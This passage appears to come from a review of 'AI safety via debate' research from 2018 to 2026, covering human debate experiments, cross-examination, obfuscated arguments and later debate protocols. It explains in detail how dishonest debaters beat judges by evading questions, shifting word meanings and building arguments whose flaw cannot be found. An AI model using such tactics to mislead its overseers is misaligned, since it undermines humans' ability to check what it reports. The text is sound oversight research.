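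Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The quote had to be genuine, but they could lie about everything else. Red described an algorithm that gradually shifts the computer from its starting state to the solution. When the judge asked for the calculation behind this, one debater said he had never done it and would need an adjournment. Blue was sure that the algorithm failed, but could not say exactly where without doing the calculation.

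They eventually found a smaller point to argue about. A quantum state gives each possible outcome a number called an *amplitude*. The squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, so the squares must add up to 1. Red's algorithm took some amplitude from one outcome and added the same amount to another. Blue quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities always sum to 1, and pointed out that Red's step breaks this rule. For example, the amplitudes could be 0.6 and 0.8, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to only 0.98. Red replied that a measurement after each step corrects the total. Blue answered that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement, and the debate reached its 3,000-word limit.

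The judge and several other people who read the transcript all picked Blue. They did not understand the subject, but they had followed the argument down to a point they could assess, much as in the 2018 proposal's example of a thousand-page proof. But this was a single debate, and the first judge had been in the room with both players. Irving and Askell presented the transcript as an illustration and said it should not count as data.

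### Physics puzzles

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a longer series of debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. It compares the task to paying a physicist for answers. If the payment depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson, the physicist has little reason to get it right. Rules that reward human experts for honesty might also work for machines.

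Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require more understanding than calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but they preferred the puzzles because judges found the concepts confusing, which meant that judges lacked capability rather than information.

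At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the debate results with the judges' answers before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. The single-explanation test is close to what later experimenters called consultancy.

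Barnes and colleagues abandoned this plan. The Mechanical Turk workers rushed, so the researchers replaced them with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Debate did not work reliably even when these judges spent about an hour on each one. The researchers then stopped comparing results with a baseline and set a target: judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They wanted to revise the rules often, and this target was quicker to check than a statistical comparison. They also wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage rather than a slight statistical one.

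Liars won the early debates largely by being evasive. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the liar asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered. Some liars also got to choose how to break down the problem, then made a series of true statements that led to the wrong answer.

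Barnes and colleagues responded by making debaters narrow the dispute in rounds:

1. Each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or contests the objections to their own argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the rounds run out, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

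This applies the halving method from the prime-counting game to ordinary arguments. To be cautious, the experimenters let the liar choose which objection to pursue.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The narrower rounds made another form of cheating easier. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement here is the volume that something takes up below the waterline. The argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses:

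| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | yes | not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | no | yes |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work, but the liar did not have to stick to one. The liar could claim to have meant only the ice if the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air if the honest debater denied that the water would spill over. The judge saw only the part in dispute, where the liar's claim was true. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch, but the explanation often failed.

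The judge could not simply punish vague language, because honest debaters also had to be vague when describing unfamiliar concepts briefly. Asking the liar what "the iceberg" meant would settle this example, but a more complicated concept might need more clarification than the judge had time to read.

The solution was *cross-examination*. When a debater makes a statement, the experimenters save a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent is now challenging, so it cannot choose whichever meaning would best defend it.

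Suppose Alice is lying about the iceberg, and Bob asks her earlier copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked again, he shows the judge the contradiction. The rules suggested letting Bob make about ten attempts and pick the answer that helped him most. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that Bob quotes.

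If the copy avoids the question, Bob can quote that too, and Alice will have trouble relying on the claim later. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. That was impossible because the list would have to cover every direction the debate could take. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later. Saving a copy of the debater for this purpose has the same effect as writing the whole list.

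Cross-examination also extends the theoretical result from 2018. In the halving method for a long computation, Alice must state what the computer's memory contains at the midpoint. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can only describe it vaguely, and many exact contents will fit her description. Some follow from the start of the computation and others lead to her false result, but none does both. Bob can't show which half is wrong until Alice commits to exact contents, which he can make her do by asking saved copies of her about individual bits. This extends debate with perfect play from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The result still assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

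### Copying people, and other problems

Experimenters can save a copy of a model, but not of a person. In one of two substitutes that Barnes and colleagues proposed, if Alice's answer about an earlier statement surprises Bob, they return to the round where she made the statement. She commits to her answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing player could keep going back forever.

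The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's partner leaves the room and later sees the debate only up to the disputed statement. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner answers the same question she did. Bob's partner then reads both answers and tries to guess which one came from Alice's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team, so Alice does best if she writes clear notes about what she means and sticks to them. The researchers had not tested this method when they published their report.

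Barnes and colleagues also worried about using cross-examination in self-play. Alice wants her saved copies to agree with one another without Bob being able to predict their answers, but Bob is also a copy of her. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, so cross-examination could keep self-play from settling on honesty.

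The group kept revising the rules in 2020. If each debater says the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell where to look. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* describes a rule that lets a debater choose which point to examine next in exchange for a small penalty. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept the penalty several times, because finding the mistake wins the debate. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps taking penalties without finding a mistake.

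Barnes and Christiano also changed the basic rule that debaters are rewarded only for winning. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. The claim usually turns out to be true, so the liar's answer usually looks better. Over many debates, rewarding wins would teach debaters to be overconfident. The new score heavily penalises confident mistakes, so that giving the true probability earns the most on average.

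The researchers also needed better judges. Workers from Positly, a service that recruits research participants, often judged carelessly, so the researchers gave them a short test. To qualify, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out people who knew too much physics. The test was a small step towards selecting superjudges, but it mainly excluded careless judges.

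### What the human experiments left undone

The debates gave reason to doubt that arguing freely in front of an intelligent judge is enough to favour the truth. OpenAI staff had found it extremely difficult to lie in the cat-and-dog game, but in the physics debates liars could win even when the judges were capable and had plenty of time. Debaters had no pixel to reveal as evidence, and the judges did not understand the concepts well enough to notice when a debater changed the meaning of a word.

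It is unknown how often the revised rules helped. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, but neither they nor Barnes and Christiano published a figure for judge accuracy or said whether judges reached 90%. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing, which was closer to "fiddling around" with the rules. Without a baseline, no one could tell how much of a judge's success was due to debate.

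The group planned a larger test. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to break the rules and offered people $30 an hour to train as honest debaters. Barnes wanted to start with a small pilot, then perhaps recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. By December, she and Christiano had run into false arguments whose flaw neither debater could find, and no change to the rules seemed to help. They turned to another way of checking what models know, and thought theory or machine-learning experiments would probably be better than human debates for studying it. By April 2021, when Filan interviewed her, Barnes had stopped working on debate.

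Most of the research programme Irving and Askell had outlined was still undone. OpenAI's physics debates did not establish whether people are above the judge threshold, whether good judges of physics are also good judges of ethics, or whether debate reduces prejudice. Larger studies of how people judge AI debaters came years later.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving became chief scientist, still recommends using people when models cannot yet carry out a method. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, asks whether judges do better if they discuss a case first, take more time, or have their opinions count for more when they are confident. It also asks researchers to test a newer form of debate with human participants, and to see whether they can replicate the benefit of cross-examination, which Michael and colleagues did not use in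 their 2023 human debates. AISI warns that such a test needs careful design because nobody can take a full snapshot of a person's state of mind.

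## 2020–2026: False arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and protocols meant to deal with them

OpenAI revised its debate rules in 2020 to stop liars from dodging questions or changing what their words meant. But liars could still build an argument so large that nobody could find the mistake in it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the bad one, and when the judge examines a step, it is almost always correct.

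### An argument with one false step

A recipe from formal logic shows how little work such an argument takes. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks a statement *X* that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

1. *X* is true.
2. If *X* is true, then *F* is true (*X* ⇒ *F*).

If both held, *F* would follow. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them is false, but Bob can't say which unless he knows whether *X* is true. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, *Y* and *Z*, that nobody can settle:

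- 1.1: *Y* ⇒ *X*
- 1.2: (*Y* ⇒ *X*) ⇒ *X*
- 2.1: *Z* ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*)
- 2.2: (*Z* ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*X* ⇒ *F*)

An "if… then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the four therefore fails, whatever the facts are:

| *X* | *Y* | *Z* | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | 1.1 |
| false | false | either | 1.2 |
| true | either | true | 2.1 |
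| true | either | false | 2.2 |

Each further round doubles the number of claims. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and one of them is false. If Bob has to choose one for the judge to check, he has about one chance in a thousand of picking the false one. Reading Alice's internal activations, as the 2018 proposal suggested, would not help him, because she doesn't know where the false claim is either.

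Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is composite, but nobody knows its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some threshold and none above it, and she chooses the threshold so that a factor is equally likely to be on either side. If Bob could reliably tell which half of her argument was false, he could factor RSA-2048. A judge might learn to distrust this particular trick, since Alice has replaced an easy question with a notoriously hard one.

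The physics debates were more worrying because, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. Eventually the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

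Honest arguments looked fairly similar to dishonest ones. The researchers partly wrote out two of the honest ones, and each already had at least 20 to 30 claims. In places, the debaters disagreed only about whether a claim was about 96% or nearly 100% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. However, the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it is unclear how well hidden the flaws were.

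### What this does to the central claim

The 2018 proposal relied on lying being harder than refuting a lie. An obfuscated argument makes lying easy and may make the lie practically impossible to refute. Bob could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar can say the same about any long honest argument. In both cases the judge sees one debater who trusts the argument, another who doubts it, and a series of steps that look correct.

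Bob may have good reasons for suspicion that he can't explain to the judge. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that Alice's approach is needlessly messy, but a layperson can't check that feeling. The judge also can't reject every argument that differs from how an expert thinks, because honest experts also have to replace their intuitions with long explanations when they talk to laypeople.

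Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose it if it were false. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only many mistakes together would overturn its conclusion. With debaters limited to polynomial time, the judge can solve only problems in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is the class of problems where one party can write out a complete proof and a fast checker, which may use random choices, can verify it. The debaters might then just as well write everything down and have a model trained to imitate a person check every step.

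Debate therefore has a requirement that was missing from the 2018 list. The honest debater must be able to find the flaw with about as much effort as the liar spent hiding it. It is not enough to argue well or to match the liar in ability. Self-play gives Bob the same abilities as Alice, but here neither of them knows where the flaw is.

Irving and colleagues had come close to raising this worry. Their prime-counting game works only because Bob has unlimited computing power. When discussing the thousand-page proof, they asked whether a debater could "sneak in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw" without the opponent pointing it out. They also asked for theories with more realistic debaters. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. They added that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary language.

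An earlier theoretical model could not have revealed the problem, because its debaters know everything. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled debates in which each statement reveals one true fact, much like a pixel in the digit experiment. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, the truth wins. With fewer turns it may not. Suppose a coin toss sets each of ten switches, and the question is whether an odd number are on. After four turns each, the judge has seen at most eight switches, so the judge's estimate is still 50%. Both debaters therefore do best to answer "50%", although they know the truth. Debate fails here because it is too short, whereas an honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument even with plenty of turns.

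### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, made sure that Bob could find the flaw by requiring Alice to write down her whole argument. The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the task and records every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

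*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a later post from the same group, gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice must find the studies, reject those with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and there may be hundreds of such decisions. For each one, Alice predicts what a human expert would decide. Bob checks her record against his own predictions, and a person judges only the decision that he disputes.

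The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power, because every step is written out and Bob can check each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved something close to the central claim under these conditions.

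They also solved a problem with random processes that the 2018 proposal had left open. Suppose Alice simulates a storm whose path depends partly on chance. She could choose gusts of wind that each look plausible but together always steer the storm away from the city. In the new protocol, she states the probability of each outcome, and she and Bob produce the random draw together, so she can't choose the result. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge samples the outcome several times to check whether Alice's figure is close enough. The same method covers human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. The honest debater then wins with high probability rather than certainty, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes an error less likely.

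The main limitation is that the models must be able to write out reasoning that a person could check in full. A language model may answer a question quickly using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of training text. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the possibility that reasoning a person could check for that answer would be about as long as the training text itself, which would make the guarantee useless in practice.

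Expanding only the step that Bob disputes saves work, but it lets Alice use an obfuscated argument again. If Alice takes 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, the full record has a million steps, while expanding only the disputed step needs about 2,000. But Bob then has to choose which of the 1,000 steps to dispute, and he may be unable to evaluate them.

The post explores a way for Bob to expose this. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the result lie. If she claims she can answer such questions and gets this one wrong, he has caught her. However, Bob can't always make a hard problem to which he secretly knows the answer. Some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input unpredictably, are as hard to construct with a known solution as to solve. A reader also pointed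 out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". A co-author replied that they had no good way to define when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against her.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate supports the protocol with proofs, not with debates between language models. Running the protocol would require one model to write complete, checkable reasoning for a long task and another to check every step reliably. Both models would also need to predict what people would say about individual steps.

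### Letting the honest side be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the short debates by changing Bob's task. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the claim is true.
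2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim than the one he gave earlier, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she got it wrong. A bigger change is worth more.
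5. Alice picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. When a part is simple enough, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each part is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which fits his view that the whole claim is false. The part Alice has to pick is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

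Code review works in a similar way. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where one is likely to be and ask for tests. If the code fails because of a bug that neither the reviewer nor the programmer can locate, the reviewer gives the programmer's claims low probabilities, and the programmer can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her gains using not much more computation than she does. On average, Alice can't tell his probabilities apart from the truth. But the proof constructs this Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so it leaves open whether ordinary training would find him.

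### The stability condition

Bob's way of defeating a false argument can also defeat a true one. Suppose all ten of Alice's parts are true, and a dishonest Bob again says that each is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. She can show only that he is slightly wrong about any one part, but together his small errors overturn her conclusion. The theorem protects honest provers by requiring that small errors about the parts have only a limited effect on the whole.

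Let *z* be the list of correct answers for the parts, and let *M* be the rule that combines them into an answer for the whole claim. Now replace *z* with a random list *z′*, in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such random list,

Pr[*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρ · ε.

The number ρ limits how much errors can grow when the parts are combined. For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 100 of the 400 positive studies must be reversed to remove the majority. If someone reverses 100 of them at random, each has a 1/4 chance of being reversed, and the conclusion always changes. The conclusion is therefore 4 times as likely to change as any one positive study, so ρ is 4.

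An argument that needs all ten of its parts is much more fragile. Reversing one part at random gives each part only a 1/10 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10. For a long mathematical proof divided this way, ρ is as large as the number of parts.

This number also affects how much training debate needs. If Alice divides a claim into ten parts, each part into ten more, and each of those into ten again, she ends up with 1,000 small pieces. In the older kind of debate, a Bob who picked parts at random would find a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows as ρ³, which is 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. The new protocol therefore has no advantage over the older one when an argument needs every part.

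Without stability, false arguments still fail because Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's rewards, but an honest Alice may lose too, even if both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate for the rest. An honest Alice also has to know the correct answer to every part she might have to defend, so she can't use an argument she doesn't understand.

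The guarantee also covers only average rewards, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. It doesn't address systematic errors in human judgement, or information that a debater might hide in the parts. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts per round. For ten parts this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is practical only for small *q*. But stability helps most when there are many parts and none matters much.

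The definition of stability has changed since 2025. An earlier version measured errors using conditional probabilities, which left a mistake in the main theorem. Three of the present authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof.

That version still treats training language models with the protocol as an open empirical question. UK AISI's series of posts, the *Debate Sequence*, presents the protocol alongside the safety case based on debate. A real test would need a prover that can divide a claim into parts it can answer itself, and an estimator whose probabilities are well calibrated and consistent with one another. Training would also have to give the estimator time to adapt to the prover, because in the theorem Alice's strategy is fixed first and Bob then plays his best reply to it.

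### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that location, the result Alice claimed there and the operation's two inputs. For a computation with *m* operations, that comes to log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

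More generally, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that an efficient debate can decide. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* of them under any protocol. Letting the judge make random choices doesn't help for the hardest problems that debate can decide.

These results assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the error and obfuscated arguments do not arise. They also use bits rather than time as their measure, and a person may need a long time to understand a single disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result is purely mathematical. A language model could use the protocol only if it could write out the whole computation or, when playing Bob, give the exact location of a mistake.

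### Learning what the judge will accept

All of these protocols assume that the debaters know or can predict how the judge decides. In training, the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that learning deserves more attention than computing power, because an AI system's advantage over people will probably come largely from facts about the world that it has learned and they haven't.

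In their model, the debaters know a set of standards that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge is actually using. For each new question, one debater proposes an answer, the two argue, and the judge says which answer the arguments support. The debaters learn only how the judge responded to the arguments they chose to make, and never see the correct answer.

For some sets of standards, cooperating debaters learn to answer correctly after a limited number of mistakes, while competing debaters never do. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that reveal the most about the judge's standard and raise objections in good faith. This is a problem for the 2018 design, but it is hard to replace competition with cooperation. Lechner and colleagues assume that cooperating debaters want to minimise their mistakes, whereas debaters compete in the original proposal because nobody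 could take that for granted. Training can't directly reward them for making fewer mistakes either, since the correct answers are unknown.

In this model, each error by the judge can lead the learner to make many mistakes. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, the rate of mistakes can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels. In debate, it may stay several times higher than the judge's error rate, however long training continues. This is a worst-case mathematical result, and Lechner and colleagues don't estimate how often real judges and questions would behave this way.

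## 2019–2022: Language models become able to argue

In 2019, while OpenAI's researchers argued about ice cubes, language models could already do one part of a debater's job, which was to find the sentence in a text that made a given answer look right. They could not yet sustain an argument. Over the next three years, they learned to write longer answers, quote sources exactly, point out flaws and reply to a person's questions. In 2022, a group at New York University paid professional writers to argue both sides of more than a thousand questions, and found that the writers' arguments did not make judges more accurate.

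### Debaters that could only quote

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used multiple-choice reading tests written for Chinese students of English. Each possible answer had its own "evidence agent", a program that picked sentences from the passage to maximize the probability a judge model assigned to that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The judge was given only the question, the possible answers and the chosen sentences.

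This setup resembles the 2018 digit experiment, with sentences in place of pixels. The agents could only quote the passage word for word. Some tried every sentence on the judge and kept the most effective one, while others learned to predict how the judge would react. Neither kind needed to know the right answers, so the agents could train on questions without labeled answers.

The chosen sentences also influenced people. On RACE, a set of tests with four possible answers per question, people who saw one sentence from the best agent chose that agent's answer 42.0% of the time. The figure was 41.6% when another person picked the sentence and 25% when there was no sentence.

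Right answers were easier to support. People chose the agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. Much of this difference existed before anyone saw evidence, because people with no sentence to read chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. The agent could only quote real sentences, but a quote still added about 15 percentage points to a wrong answer, nearly doubling its support, compared with about 22 points for a right answer.

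The judge models were easier to mislead. One test passage is a conversation about how the world might change in fifty years, and the question is what the speakers are discussing. For each of the three possible answers, an agent found a single sentence that raised the judge's confidence in that answer above 99%.

Perez and colleagues also had the agents compete, and showed people the sentences the agents chose. People then answered up to 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly after reading about three sentences, compared with 82.3% after reading the whole passage of about eighteen. Most of the benefit seems to have come from finding the relevant part of the text, and competition may have contributed little. Readers scored 73.5% when a person picked the most useful sentences without defending any answer, and 69.7% when a simple program picked the sentences most similar to the question.

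### Models that know more than the person asking

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write whole paragraphs on almost any subject. It could also do many tasks without further training if the prompt included a few examples. Researchers who wanted a model to produce a new kind of text, such as an argument with supporting quotations, no longer had to start by paying people to write thousands of examples. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave a few examples to Gopher, a large DeepMind model, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked people to pick out the good ones. They noted that models such as GPT-3 and Gopher had only recently made this approach viable.

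GPT-3 also gave researchers a more realistic system to supervise. It might contain more medical knowledge than someone asking it for advice. But it was trained to continue text, so its answer might not be the best advice it could give, and the person asking might not be able to tell.

Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that researchers should start working on this problem with existing models. By "narrowly superhuman" she meant models that are, or could become, better than people at a particular task. She wanted researchers to practise helping people oversee such models, using methods that might later work for other tasks and more capable models.

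But if the people who supervise a model also decide whether the supervision worked, they may simply approve whatever looks good to them. The solution became known as *sandwiching*, because the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model could do better than one group of people but on which a second group, the experts, can reliably tell what is right.
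2. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, without help from the experts.
3. The experts check the answers.
4. If the answers are poor, the researchers change the method of supervision and try again.

If the task is to answer questions about a long text, the experts can be people who have read all of it and the non-experts people who have seen only part of it, so the experts don't need years of study. Irving and Askell had asked for similar tasks in 2019, but in sandwiching a model supplies the knowledge that the judge lacks.

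Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using about the simplest method of supervision available. People asked a model whatever they liked and used its replies to answer two sets of hard questions. Bowman and colleagues reported that this worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" and described the result as a proof of concept for sandwiching. Nobody argued against the model, so the setup was more like open consultancy than debate, but people could ask for clarification, which the 2018 rules had not allowed.

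### Quotations that a judge can check

In a debate about a text, genuine quotations serve the same purpose as revealed pixels did in the image games. But a language model can easily invent quotations, so the debate needs a way to prevent this.

Menick and colleagues, who included Irving, dealt with this in a system called GopherCite. It answers a question as follows:

1. A search engine finds relevant web pages.
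2. Gopher reads from them and writes an answer, the title of a page and a quotation, in a fixed format.
3. While Gopher is writing the quotation, the software blocks any word that would make it differ from the page.
4. Gopher repeats this to produce up to 64 answers, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, picks the best.

After brief training, Gopher could copy quotations perfectly about 75% of the time even without the software. With the software, every quotation was genuine.

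People then checked whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. GopherCite passed on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. If it declined to answer the 30% of questions it was least sure about, it passed on roughly 90% of the remaining factual questions and 80% of the remaining explanation questions. Much of its success came from choosing among many attempts. It passed on only 50.4% of the factual questions when people saw its first answer instead of the best of 64.

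A quotation can be genuine without being useful. When Menick and colleagues forced Gopher to quote exactly but gave it only a few examples instead of training it, its answers passed for only 20.7% of the questions that asked for an explanation.

A genuine and relevant quotation can also support a false answer. The web page may be wrong or describe a fictional world, or the model may choose a misleading sentence from a reliable page. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, and found no improvement in truthfulness. GopherCite had no opponent to quote the sentence that would have corrected a misleading impression. Menick and colleagues suggested studying whether debate could discourage misleading quotations.

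### Saying what is wrong with an answer

Irving suggested in 2019 that the first step towards debate be a single objection to a model's answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried something very similar at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their model had to find flaws in answers written by models and people, whereas IBM's Project Debater, which could already rebut arguments, debated people.

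Most of the tests by Saunders and colleagues used summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the text later reveals that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A model summarised the setting as a medieval kingdom. The objection was that the summary should mention the video game. Saunders and colleagues trained models on human-written objections like this one.

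They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in other summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw eight objections from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had hidden a flaw in theirs. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's objections.

People might have accepted every objection the model offered, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the objections. The writers considered 71% valid when people had the model's help and 73% when people did not. The model therefore helped people find more real flaws without making them noticeably worse at rejecting false ones. But people with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and the model's objections were less helpful than objections written by people.

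The setup also lacked a second model to defend the summary. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading objection to a good answer may look the same as a sound objection to a bad one.

A debater must also be able to put what it knows into words. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries of the same text and compared two ways of choosing between them:

- The model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
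- The model wrote an objection to each summary, people judged how serious the objections were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious one.

The model's own estimates led to better choices, which suggests that it could detect some flaws it could not explain. Larger models wrote better objections, but the gap between their ability to detect flaws and their ability to explain them stayed about the same. This gap matters for debate because a judge can act only on what a debater says.

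The evidence for this gap is mixed. The gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but not on addition problems or reading tests. On summaries, the model's estimates may have depended partly on style. If some writers tend to make more mistakes, a model could learn to recognise their style without detecting any particular mistake.

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues, who included the alignment researcher Jan Leike, wrote that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". They thought researchers could now use existing models for experiments on scalable oversight, including some similar to debate. They were less sure that larger models would keep getting better at criticising themselves. Their models had learned by imitating people, and they did not know whether the trend would continue if training instead rewarded one model for its answers and another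 for its objections, roughly as debate would.

### Professional writers as debaters

People could still stand in for the models, as they had at OpenAI. To measure whether good arguments help a judge, researchers needed many questions that paid writers could answer but judges could not.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had provided a suitable set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, mostly old science fiction, that average roughly 4,000 words. The question writers read each text in full. Other people then tried to answer with only 45 seconds to skim or search the text. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of these people got them wrong. People without the time limit answered 93.5% of a sample correctly.

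The best model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the best models of the time could read only a few hundred words at once, so even one that wrote well would have struggled to argue about a story this long.

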